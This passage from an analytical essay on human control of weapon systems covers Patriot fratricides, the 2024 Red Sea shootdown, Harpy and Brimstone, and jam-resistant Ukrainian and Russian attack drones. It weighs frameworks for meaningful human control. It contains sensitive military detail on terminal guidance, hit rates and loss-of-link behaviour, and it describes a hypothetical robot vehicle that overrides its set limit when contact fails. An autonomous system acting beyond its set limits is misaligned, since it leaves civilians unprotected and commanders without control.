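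This battery may not have been operating at L4 in the strict sense. The board says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person acted, but Hawley attributes both of that spring's fatal shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. For a crew with this training, launching the missile themselves may have differed little from letting the system launch it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

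On 2 April, US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was on a bombing run near Karbala, as CBS News reported, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the defence from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted his batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile with its own seeker, so it homed in on White's F/A-18 and killed him.

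The safeguard failed because it depended on keeping the launchers on standby. Standby made the batteries wait for a person, as at L3, but returning a launcher to ready put them back at L4. An order that sounded like preparation therefore changed the level of control while a false target was already on the screen. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

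False tracks were a known problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on such failures, reproduces a television reporter's account of Patriot operators who kept seeing missiles that were not there. It also describes an American F-16 pilot who found that a radar had targeted him and fired on what turned out to be a Patriot battery.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because, in its view, he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the officer and the crews did what the Army had taught them to do. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings, and that White's father did not hold the young operators responsible. It is easy to blame the last person who could have intervened when everyone else's decisions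 were made earlier, and easier still when that person had a formal veto but little practical ability to use it.

Sharkey cites the two shootings as errors that come from having to veto quickly, although he dates them to 2004. The Tornado case partly supports his argument. With more time, the classification would probably have been corrected, but the Patriot crew's training discouraged them from using even the minute they had. The F/A-18 case fits less well, because the officer did not know he had ordered a launch and so could not veto it.

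### What a veto needs

To stop a mistaken attack, an operator must notice that something is wrong, which usually requires information that the software lacks or has ignored. The operator must also know what the system will do next, and have the time and confidence to overrule it. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado lacked the information and the confidence. In the F/A-18 case, the officer at battalion headquarters misjudged what the system would do.

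Supervision itself makes these conditions harder to meet. Operators of an automatic system have little to do for long periods and then must understand a crisis at once. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that operators could stop the Patriot's automatic mode but had few other ways to control it. In his view, an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the console.

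Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, propose three conditions for meaningful human control: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they have enough information to know that an attack is lawful, and the weapon's design and the operators' training make effective control possible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado consciously decided to fire. Their case shows why the other conditions matter, because a person can make a conscious decision and still have no way of discovering that it is mistaken.

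### Rare errors and crowded skies

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Over 30 days, the Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

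When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets in 41,000 flights, against nine real ones. In practice, two of the 11 Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. That is about one in 20,000 flights, but 18 per cent of engagements. None of the 11 was against a real anti-radiation missile, and the only time a battery fired at a target identified as one, it was a friendly aircraft.

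The board also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" because air defence systems shared so little information. It thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

### What changed afterwards

The most drastic change came straight after White's death, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, and Hawley says the decision in effect removed the Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody was harmed as a result. The restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

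Other measures dealt with the causes more directly. The RAF's commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a controller after each take-off. The Defense Science Board asked for protected return corridors for aircraft, and for software, displays and training that gave operators more control. The Army added oversight to firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

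Trusting the system too little can also be dangerous. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, because a crew that checked every track could be overwhelmed. American policy makes an exception for this kind of defence. He asks crews to learn when the system deserves trust, which takes long practice with difficult cases.

### Why the close-in guns draw little objection

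Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range. MANTIS is a German gun system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, and Israel's Iron Dome fires interceptors at rockets. All three can respond faster than people, yet they have drawn little humanitarian objection.

Automatic defences against rockets are easier to justify mainly because of what they fire at. An incoming rocket is a military objective throughout its flight, whereas the status of a lorry or a soldier can change. Nobody is aboard, so the objection that a machine should not decide whether a person dies hardly applies. A gun's engagement also lasts only seconds and covers a small space that the crew can often keep clear, so whoever switches it on has a fair idea of what it might hit. This last argument is weaker for Iron Dome, which covers a much larger area, but its interceptors protect towns, so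 humanitarian and military considerations both favour using it.

All of this assumes that the incoming object really is a rocket or a missile. The Patriots in Iraq were defending against missiles too. One scholarly proposal would allow L4 only for defence against objects. That rule could have permitted both fatal engagements, because the software had classified each target as an object with nobody aboard. The rule limits only what a weapon is meant to hit, so it protects aircrew and passengers only when their aircraft is classified correctly.

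The people killed in 2003 were military aircrew, whom the rules on protecting civilians do not cover, but the same mistake could destroy an airliner. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in software development contribute to military accidents, examines both the Patriot shootings and a 1988 case in which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

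A rough calculation shows how much the presence of airliners changes the decision to fire. Suppose a missile would kill *M* people if the crew held fire, and an aircraft in its place would carry *N*. Counting only lives, firing leads to fewer deaths on average only when the probability that the object is a missile exceeds *N* / (*M* + *N*). With ten people at the battery and two in a military jet, the threshold is one in six. With 150 in an airliner, it is 94 per cent. Nine of the 11 Patriot engagements, or 82 per cent, were against real missiles. That is above the threshold for the jet but below the one for the airliner, so a setting that is defensible over a closed battlefield may not be near a civil air route.

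### The same causes in 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. After months of attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, the ship's crew had mistaken the jets for hostile missiles. The two crew members of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected in time. The second missile missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

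| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Super Hornets, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile, from a false track | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Identification | IFF fault on the aircraft, and one code missing at the battery | Interceptor found the jet while searching for a missile that did not exist | Repeated IFF faults in the preceding weeks |
| Shared information | Radio relay through another battery | Headquarters misjudged the batteries' mode | Data link unreliable, and down for three hours that evening |
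| Launch | Crew fired | Automatic, once a launcher was ready | Captain decided to fire |

Most of the causes of the 2003 Patriot incidents recurred. The cruiser's crew wrongly believed that their IFF and data link were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough. The cruiser and its carrier had been apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea.

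In this case, however, the captain himself chose to fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators called his decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew. Requiring a person's approval would therefore not have prevented this shooting, since the captain gave it.

The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed. That is hard to reconcile with the IFF trouble, since the crew's trust in the equipment was harmful only because the equipment was unreliable. A later case also suggests caution about blaming the crew. *Machine Failing* recalls that the Navy first blamed the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain for a fatal collision in 2017, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

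After a warning reached the strike group over the radio ("Stop shooting at us"), the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. On an automatic system facing several tracks, that would have been far too long. A policy that relies on a veto should name who may stop the firing and make crews rehearse stopping it. It should also require crews to leave automatic mode when IFF or data links fail, unless incoming missiles are arriving too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

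## Munitions that search after launch: Harpy and Brimstone

A Patriot crew watches the attack and can try to stop it. At L5, nobody watches the attack or can try to stop it, and people control the munition only through the target type, search area and running time they set before launch. Civilians are safe only if those settings still suit the area when the munition strikes, which may be minutes or hours after launch.

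### Nine hours over an assigned area

The Harpy NG is an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. It can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours and dive on a radar it detects without human approval.

This endurance gives the weapon much of its military value. The crew of an air-defence radar can switch it off when they fear an attack, which leaves an ordinary radar-seeking missile with little to follow. A munition that circles for hours can wait for the radar to come back on. Meanwhile, the crew must either keep the radar off, so that it guides no missiles, or turn it on and risk losing it. The attacker also doesn't have to send a pilot within range of the air defences.

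The hours that the Harpy NG spends searching also create the danger to civilians. It can detect a radar but can recognise little of what else is nearby. An enemy crew may move a mobile radar from an empty field to a spot beside a hospital, or a bus may stop next to the radar. The attack may then be disproportionate, but nobody weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage again.

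### Why Britain put a person back in control

Brimstone is a British missile that jets fire at armoured vehicles. In its original mode, the pilot fires it towards a designated area, where it searches with its own radar and attacks a vehicle that matches its target profile. It cannot loiter, so a pilot has reason to fire it only when convinced there are targets in the area.

The Royal Air Force wanted such a weapon to keep its aircrew alive. Think Defence, a British defence website, traces the idea to the Cold War, when RAF analysts expected a war too short for Britain to train new crews or take delivery of new aircraft. The Ministry of Defence reissued the requirement in 1992 and asked for a completely autonomous weapon that aircraft could release from a safe distance, by day or night and in any weather. In trials in 2005, 30 of 31 missiles hit their targets, which included tanks and armoured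 personnel carriers. These hits on a test range are not evidence that the missile would avoid civilian vehicles such as buses.

Brimstone's radar could distinguish a tank from a truck, which was what mattered in a war against tank divisions. But insurgents in Afghanistan drove trucks, so selecting targets by vehicle type no longer excluded most civilians. According to Defense Media Network, a pickup full of insurgents looked much the same to the radar as a school bus full of children. The rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until impact, and FlightGlobal called the original seeker "incompatible" with those rules.

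According to the Washington think tank CSIS, the RAF issued an urgent requirement in 2007 for a laser seeker and better software. With laser guidance, a person selects the target (L1) and has to keep it in view while pointing a laser at it, and the missile homes in on the reflection. The manufacturer had offered a laser-guided version in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up. The new version first flew on operations over Iraq in December 2008. By Think Defence's figures, it cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original missile.

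Human control also made the missile more useful. Crews could now attack buildings and fast-moving vehicles as well as armour, and in Libya in 2011 a single laser-equipped Brimstone destroyed a tank in an alley without damaging the buildings around it. But somebody must stay close enough to see the target. This was a small risk against insurgents with few weapons that could threaten a jet, but an attacker could lose aircraft and crews to an army with modern air defences.

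That probably explains why Britain added a mode instead of replacing one. FlightGlobal reported that most British Brimstones at first kept the radar-only seeker, and MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) still lists a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once. Britain therefore treated human selection of targets as a requirement of one kind of war. A future commander with different rules of engagement could return the missile to L5 without changing any hardware.

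### How a judgement goes out of date

A simple model shows how much the length of a search matters. Suppose a commander knows that an area is empty of civilians at launch, and that civilians then enter at random at an average rate of *r* an hour. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is

*P*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*)

The rates below are illustrative.

| Average arrivals | After 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 9 hours |
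|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 an hour (a remote area) | 99% | 90% | 41% |
| 0.2 an hour | 98% | 82% | 17% |
| 12 an hour (a country road) | 37% | Almost nil | Almost nil |

In the remote area, a commander who judged the area empty is almost certainly still right after five minutes, but more likely wrong than right after nine hours. The second row shows what happens if traffic is twice what the commander estimated. The chance that the area is still empty hardly changes for a five-minute search, but falls from 41 to 17 per cent after nine hours. A commander therefore needs to know much more about how people use the area for a long search than for a short one.

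A short search can be unsafe in some places, because five minutes beside the road is riskier than nine hours in the remote area. The risk also depends on the size of the area searched. If arrivals are proportional to area, a commander who halves the area can double the search time without changing the risk.

Civilians do not arrive at random. Farmers return to their fields at dawn, and families fleeing an attack may come down the same road together, so fighting can change the rate of arrivals. The model also counts arrivals rather than deaths, so it measures only how long the commander's information stays accurate. It does not measure the danger to civilians, because someone at one end of a large search area may be in no danger from a strike at the other.

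### The case for deciding beforehand

The Dutch government has defended what it calls a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful human control while they plan an attack. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too permissive. Planners can make an informed decision about a bridge or fixed radar station they have located on a map, but they can decide much less about targets that appear during the mission. The Dutch approach also places no human restraint on the weapon once it is in use.

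Nathan Wood (2026), who works on the ethics of autonomous systems, gives a fuller defence of unsupervised weapons. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that people need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop. If meaningful control had to be direct and continuous, laying an anti-tank mine or firing long-range artillery would be wrong in itself, which he thinks is clearly false.

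His main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its user can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when enemy tanks are still in the field but farmers have gone home. The user can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, give it a list of markings it must not strike, and program it to switch off after an hour. These choices rule out some mistakes in advance. In the model, attacking at night lowers the rate of arrivals and the automatic switch-off shortens the time.

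Wood also argues that people can have less control over a strike they approve than over one they have only planned, because someone who defers to software's recommendations has handed over the judgement, while someone who sends out an autonomous weapon must first think through the targets, the bystanders and the limits. The officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations support the point about deferring to software. The point about autonomous weapons depends on the planner doing that thinking, which a hurried officer can skip by reusing yesterday's search area. Wood assumes from the start that users act in good faith.

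### Putting the limits in writing

Requiring a document is one way to make planners think. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" for weapons that will operate out of human reach. Devitt models them on advance care directives, in which patients set out the treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

Before deployment, a team including the commander, lawyers and technical experts would study the weapon in simulation, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up long, uneventful missions. The commander would then sign a directive covering the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it may operate in, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for which functions. Devitt argues that if a use of an autonomous weapon is justified,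 a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. She does not endorse any particular weapon.

Her proposal also addresses the problem of lapsing attention during live supervision. Someone watching a munition circle for nine hours will stop paying proper attention long before the end, much as Patriot operators did during long periods of boredom. An operator may well exercise more judgement in an hour spent on a simulation that compresses the whole mission than in the nine-hour watch.

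Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. There is a good deal of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways nobody discussed. She replies that militaries can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that it will not depart from what they authorised. This only partly answers the objection, because a relative or doctor can see when a directive does not fit the patient's case, but nobody is beside a munition out of radio contact to notice that its directive is mistaken, and the munition is certain to follow it.

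Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues use the term differently in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). They start from mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent in a form it can process, and could divide the task and pass parts of it to other machines. Devitt wants commanders to spell out the permitted actions, but Hepworth and colleagues doubt that anyone can always predict what the machine will do. They would instead design the machine's constraints and preferences to resemble the legal and ethical considerations that guide a human commander.

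The worked example is a fictional robot vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

This is sensible when the purpose is to save a life, but it would be a dangerous precedent for a weapon. The apparent limit was only one consideration, and the purpose of the mission outweighed it as soon as the radio failed. If a munition treated the edge of its search area the same way, people just outside that area would have no protection at the moment when nobody could intervene.

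### Whether the commander can foresee the result

Amoroso and Tamburrini have since strengthened their case against relying on planning alone with the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's idea of "robust tracking control". A commander has this control over an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations when the commander gives the order, and in none of them when the commander does not.

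A commander may want a munition to destroy an enemy radar without harming any civilians. If a drone is filming the radar in an empty field and the munition will arrive within five minutes, the order to launch achieves this in nearly every situation consistent with what the commander knows. Over nine hours, however, the radar might stay where it is, its crew might drive it to a school, or a family might stop beside it. The same order has a different result in each case, so the commander does not control which result occurs.

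Wood replies that people control their actions and the processes those actions set in motion, but never fully control outcomes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing knows that civilians may be inside, but still controls the grenade. Even someone who fires blindly into the air controls the rifle, though they are criminally negligent. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches the anti-tank weapon knowing that it might hit a bulldozer is in control and remains responsible if it does.

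He is right that no standard can demand certainty, since a bystander can step in front of a bullet. But Himmelreich does not require certainty. He accepts that a commander may control only the probability of an outcome, so a commander could satisfy his condition by keeping the risk to civilians below, say, 1 per cent in every situation that might plausibly arise. The grenade is also a weak comparison for a long search, because it explodes seconds after the soldier has looked at the building, and the soldier's information has had almost no time to go out of date.

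Another weakness of Wood's account is that, if firing blindly into the air counts as control, control does little to protect anyone unless people use it carefully. Courts may also reject his claim about responsibility, because a commander who knew only that a mistake was possible may lack the intent or knowledge needed for a conviction.

In practice the two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. Wood requires users to understand a weapon well enough to "reasonably foresee the outcomes", and he thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time. He also rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, because users could not know what those weapons would do. These duties of the user address largely the same concerns as robust tracking control.

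### Limits that both sides could accept

Both positions seem compatible with a rule that lets a commander launch only if the risk to civilians will stay acceptably low throughout the search, even if the commander's estimates are somewhat wrong. The ICRC also wants limits on time and area, and the model gives an idea of how tight they might need to be.

In the remote area with 0.1 arrivals an hour, a commander who wants at least a 95 per cent chance that no civilian has entered can allow a search of about 31 minutes. Keeping that chance even if twice as many people arrive as expected reduces the limit to about 15 minutes. On the open sea or deep in a desert, where the rate might be one arrival in a thousand hours, a nine-hour search would still leave a 99 per cent chance that no civilian has entered. The risk depends on both time and place, so a single time limit for every weapon would be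 too strict in some places and too lax in others.

Somebody should have observed the area shortly before launch, or civilians should have little reason to enter it. The target type should include only objects that are military by nature and that the sensor cannot confuse with anything civilian likely to be there. That would exclude people and pickup trucks, whatever the time limit. The weapon should switch itself off when its time runs out, and losing radio contact should never widen its limits.

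Some uses of Brimstone would easily pass. If a pilot identifies a particular line of tanks and fires several missiles at it, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but the pilot has still chosen what to destroy. Amoroso and Tamburrini's later work accepts this use, and also accepts missiles locked on to a target that a person has selected. The two sides would probably disagree about a box that the pilot cannot see into. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not allow it, because no person has chosen the vehicle that the missile hits. Wood's argument would permit it wherever there are no similar civilian vehicles. His argument is stronger for an armoured column that scouts have just reported in open desert, but the Afghan experience shows how quickly his condition can fail.

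These limits would barely affect Brimstone, because its search is short anyway, but they would make the Harpy NG much less useful, since its value comes from being able to wait. It could still search for nine hours over the sea or an empty desert. Over populated land, it would have to search only briefly, or a person would have to approve each dive over a radio link that the enemy will try to jam.

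## Drones that finish an attack without a radio link

Drone pilots in Ukraine face radio jamming every day. Most small attack drones need a person to steer them by live video, and a drone that loses its signal usually crashes or drifts off course. Engineers on both sides have therefore written software that completes the attack after the signal fails. Most of it follows a target the pilot has marked, but some appears to select targets itself.

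### From the pilot to the software

A Ukrainian pilot might hunt supply lorries with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that the pilot steers using its camera picture and flies into the target. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes how the pilot hands control to the drone.

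The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target. When the pilot recognises a lorry and flips a switch, a red square appears around it on the screen. From then on the software flies the drone. In a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs $50 to $100, one algorithm tracks the lorry and another steers, while a neural network keeps correcting the lorry's outline. With the VGI-9, a widely used competing module, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak spot while the link lasts.

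A drone can lose its radio link before it reaches its target. Portable Russian jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, hills and buildings get in the way, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that the Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through Starlink satellites, can lose its connection to them in a steep dive. A drone designed to finish the attack without a link can still carry on and hit the target, such as a lorry.

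The software takes control when the pilot marks the lorry, and later jamming only removes the pilot's chance to intervene. Because a person has already chosen the object and started the attack, this is L1 with automatic steering rather than an autonomous weapon. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but a shell flies to a fixed place, while the drone follows the lorry and may strike it in surroundings the pilot had not judged before the link failed.

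Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the software flies the final 100 to 1,000 metres. CSIS reports that some systems can lock on from 2 kilometres in good conditions. If the drone flies at 25 metres a second, an assumed speed, it reaches a stationary target 100 metres away in 4 seconds, one 300 metres away in 12, and one 2 kilometres away in 80. If the lorry drives away at 15 metres a second, a drone that starts 300 metres behind needs 30 seconds to catch it instead of 12. The lorry covers 450 metres in that time, which may be enough to reach a village that the pilot never saw.

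### Five to ten drones, or one or two

According to CSIS, this software raises the share of attacks that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Skilled pilots flying by hand hit 30–50 per cent of the time. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. The last column assumes that attempts are independent.

| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Misses per hit | Drones needed for a 90 per cent chance of a hit |
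|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, typical | 10–20% | 5–10 | 4–9 | 11–22 |
| By hand, skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 1–2.3 | 4–7 |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 | 0.25–0.4 | 2 |

The study's own estimate is similar: one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with companies that make drones and software, not from a controlled trial. People from several organisations agreed on them, but some of them sell the product. The standard for a hit is loose, since users expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which is close enough for a tank or a trench but not for one car in a row of parked cars. Ukraine bought only 10,000 drones with such software in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones, and units may have saved those 10,000 for the most suitable targets.

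Breaking Defense and other outlets repeated the rates without adding a separate measurement. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, was more restrained in El HuffPost's August 2026 report, calling the function quite useful because pilots so often lose the signal just before impact. The software removes a common cause of failure, so a large improvement is plausible, but a factor of four or more is probably too high for a skilled pilot.

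Training also becomes much shorter. Soldiers can learn to use these functions in 30 minutes to a day, so an army can replace lost pilots quickly. But this also means less experienced people choose the targets, and the software that helps them hit a lorry does not detect whether it is carrying shells or flour.

### Fewer misses, and no way to break off

A drone that misses its target may still explode elsewhere. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, a unit needs to launch about 670 drones to destroy 100 lorries, and about 570 of them miss. At 75 per cent, it needs about 130, and about 30 miss. Many of the misses would fall in empty fields, but near a town, fewer misses could save lives.

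As with faster targeting software, though, a unit may use the gain to attack more targets. With the same 670 drones, it could instead hit 500 lorries. If 2 per cent of the vehicles that pilots mark are really civilian, the number of civilian vehicles hit rises from two to ten. Needing fewer drones per hit also changes which targets seem worth attacking. A commander who expects a hit to take eight drones will probably save them for a tank or a gun, but one who expects it to take one or two can use them on a van that might belong to the enemy.

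The other danger is that nobody can call the drone off. On the country road in the Harpy example, with 12 arrivals an hour, the chance that at least one civilian arrives is about 4 per cent during a 12-second approach from 300 metres and about 23 per cent during an 80-second approach from 2 kilometres. A working link would not protect all of these civilians, because the signal is delayed by two to three seconds, according to CSIS, and the pilot also needs time to react. If delay and reaction together take four seconds, the pilot could not stop a drone that locks on at 100 metres even with a link. With a link, the pilot would have eight seconds to stop an attack from 300 metres and 76 seconds to stop one from 2 kilometres. A longer lock-on range therefore helps a drone beat a jammer but makes losing the link more dangerous to civilians.

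The software can also follow the wrong object. If a bus passes in front of the lorry, the tracker may switch to the bus. A pilot with live video would see the red square move, but without video nobody would know until afterwards.

Surrender is harder to allow for, because the drone itself may prompt it. A soldier who hears a drone coming may drop his rifle and raise his hands in the seconds when the pilot can no longer see him. One captured Russian quoted by CSIS had seen only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he gave himself up. On a battlefield like that, the video link may be the only way anyone can notice a surrender. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser quoted in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, doubts that a machine could notice one.

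A radio link to a pilot protects people only if the pilot wants to spare them. The same report describes Ukrainian civilians who feel "hunted" by remotely piloted drones while they shop or go to school.

### Following a target or finding another one

If smoke or trees hide the lorry for a few seconds, the software has to find it again, which engineers call reacquisition. If three lorries of the same model are on the road and the software cannot tell them apart, it has a one in three chance of returning to the one the pilot marked. If the designers let the software accept any lorry of that type, the pilot's choice no longer determines what the drone hits, and the drone is operating at L5, as the Harpy does from launch.

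An army can cross this line by changing only the software. The Fourth Law told CSIS that automatic guidance over the last stretch of an attack was the first of five steps towards full autonomy. It was already testing neural networks that find and track targets unaided, and it hoped that pilots would eventually only have to launch the drone and give it a point on the map. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an intermediate arrangement, in which an operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone searches there after losing contact. He would not give it much more independence than that, because a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side's troops.

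### Which drones already choose for themselves

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of it. The operators sent a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, towards a petrol station and left its software to pick the exact aim point, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old accounting student and two men.

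According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone had no antennas for remote control, and its computer held unencrypted pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object it should attack. The missing antennas would prove little alone, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, because a drone can also fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates. The code is more important, but it was read by Ukrainian investigators, who belong to one side in the war, and the many outlets that covered the attack all relied on the same investigation. Still, reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers inside were its own. Together, this is good evidence that Russia is testing such weapons, and reasonably good evidence that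 it used one in this attack.

The deaths are weaker evidence about the dangers of machine recognition, because the drone hit a wall rather than a wrongly chosen target. The people who launched it had sent it to a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials, cited in HotNews.ro's *Peste câțiva ani, vom trăi într-un film Terminator*, say Russia's tests there have targeted petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. If the station served no military purpose, attacking it violated the principle of distinction, whether a person or a program picked the tank.

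Russia has also used the V2U, a loitering munition with the same kind of computer, since February 2025. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says that the V2U and the newer Geran-4 identify and select targets by themselves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Its standard for end-to-end autonomy, which includes planning a route and deciding how to strike, may partly explain the inconsistency. A drone could fall short of that standard and still count as an autonomous weapon under the usual definition.

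On the Ukrainian side, the most serious claim concerns a test near Chasiv Yar in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts a New Scientist report that ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone developer who disclosed the test, said there was no link and no video. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Drones with these instructions would also attack wounded soldiers and any civilians they encountered.

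Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) cautioned in mid-August that the claim came from this one industry figure and that Kyiv had not confirmed it. A week later the New York Times quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, as saying that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Ukraine had recently tested another autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. Fedorov was well placed to know, so his account makes the claim considerably stronger, though he may have meant a different test.

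Accounts differ on how the Hornet selects its targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites experts who told the BBC that the drone finds and tracks targets itself after Ukraine launches it towards an area. Zhluktenko says that an operator picks the target and that every system Ukraine has deployed keeps a meaningful role for people. Both could be true if the software finds vehicles and an operator approves one over the satellite link, but neither account covers what the drone does if the link fails before anyone has approved a target.

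Disputes like this may become harder to resolve, because a drone with no link sends back no video and leaves no record of an operator's commands. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the Molniya's instructions only because nobody had encrypted them. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, and that encryption would also hinder anyone investigating an unlawful attack by a Ukrainian drone.

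### What the drone should do when the link fails

Designers have to settle this before launch, and they have more choices than stopping or carrying on.

| When the link fails, the drone | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Aborts and disarms | A jammer defeats every drone it reaches | Low, apart from falling debris |
| Circles until the link returns | Uses up the battery, and fails if the jamming continues | Low while it waits, if it must then get fresh approval |
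| Returns to its launch site | Loses the attack but may save the drone, if it can navigate without GPS | Low, though it carries explosives back over its own side |
| Flies straight on until a pilot regains control | Small if the jamming ends before the target, otherwise the attack fails | Low, since it selects nothing meanwhile |
| Continues against the marked target only | Small, though some targets escape by hiding | People near the target, and anyone surrendering, for the last seconds |
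| Searches for another target | Smallest | Anyone who resembles the target, for as long as the drone can fly |

The VGI-9 can already fly straight through a jammed zone, using a feature its makers call cruise control. The pilot locks the drone's height, speed and direction before it enters the zone, then looks for a target on the far side. This overcomes some jamming while the pilot still chooses the target, but it does not help when the jammer is protecting the target itself.

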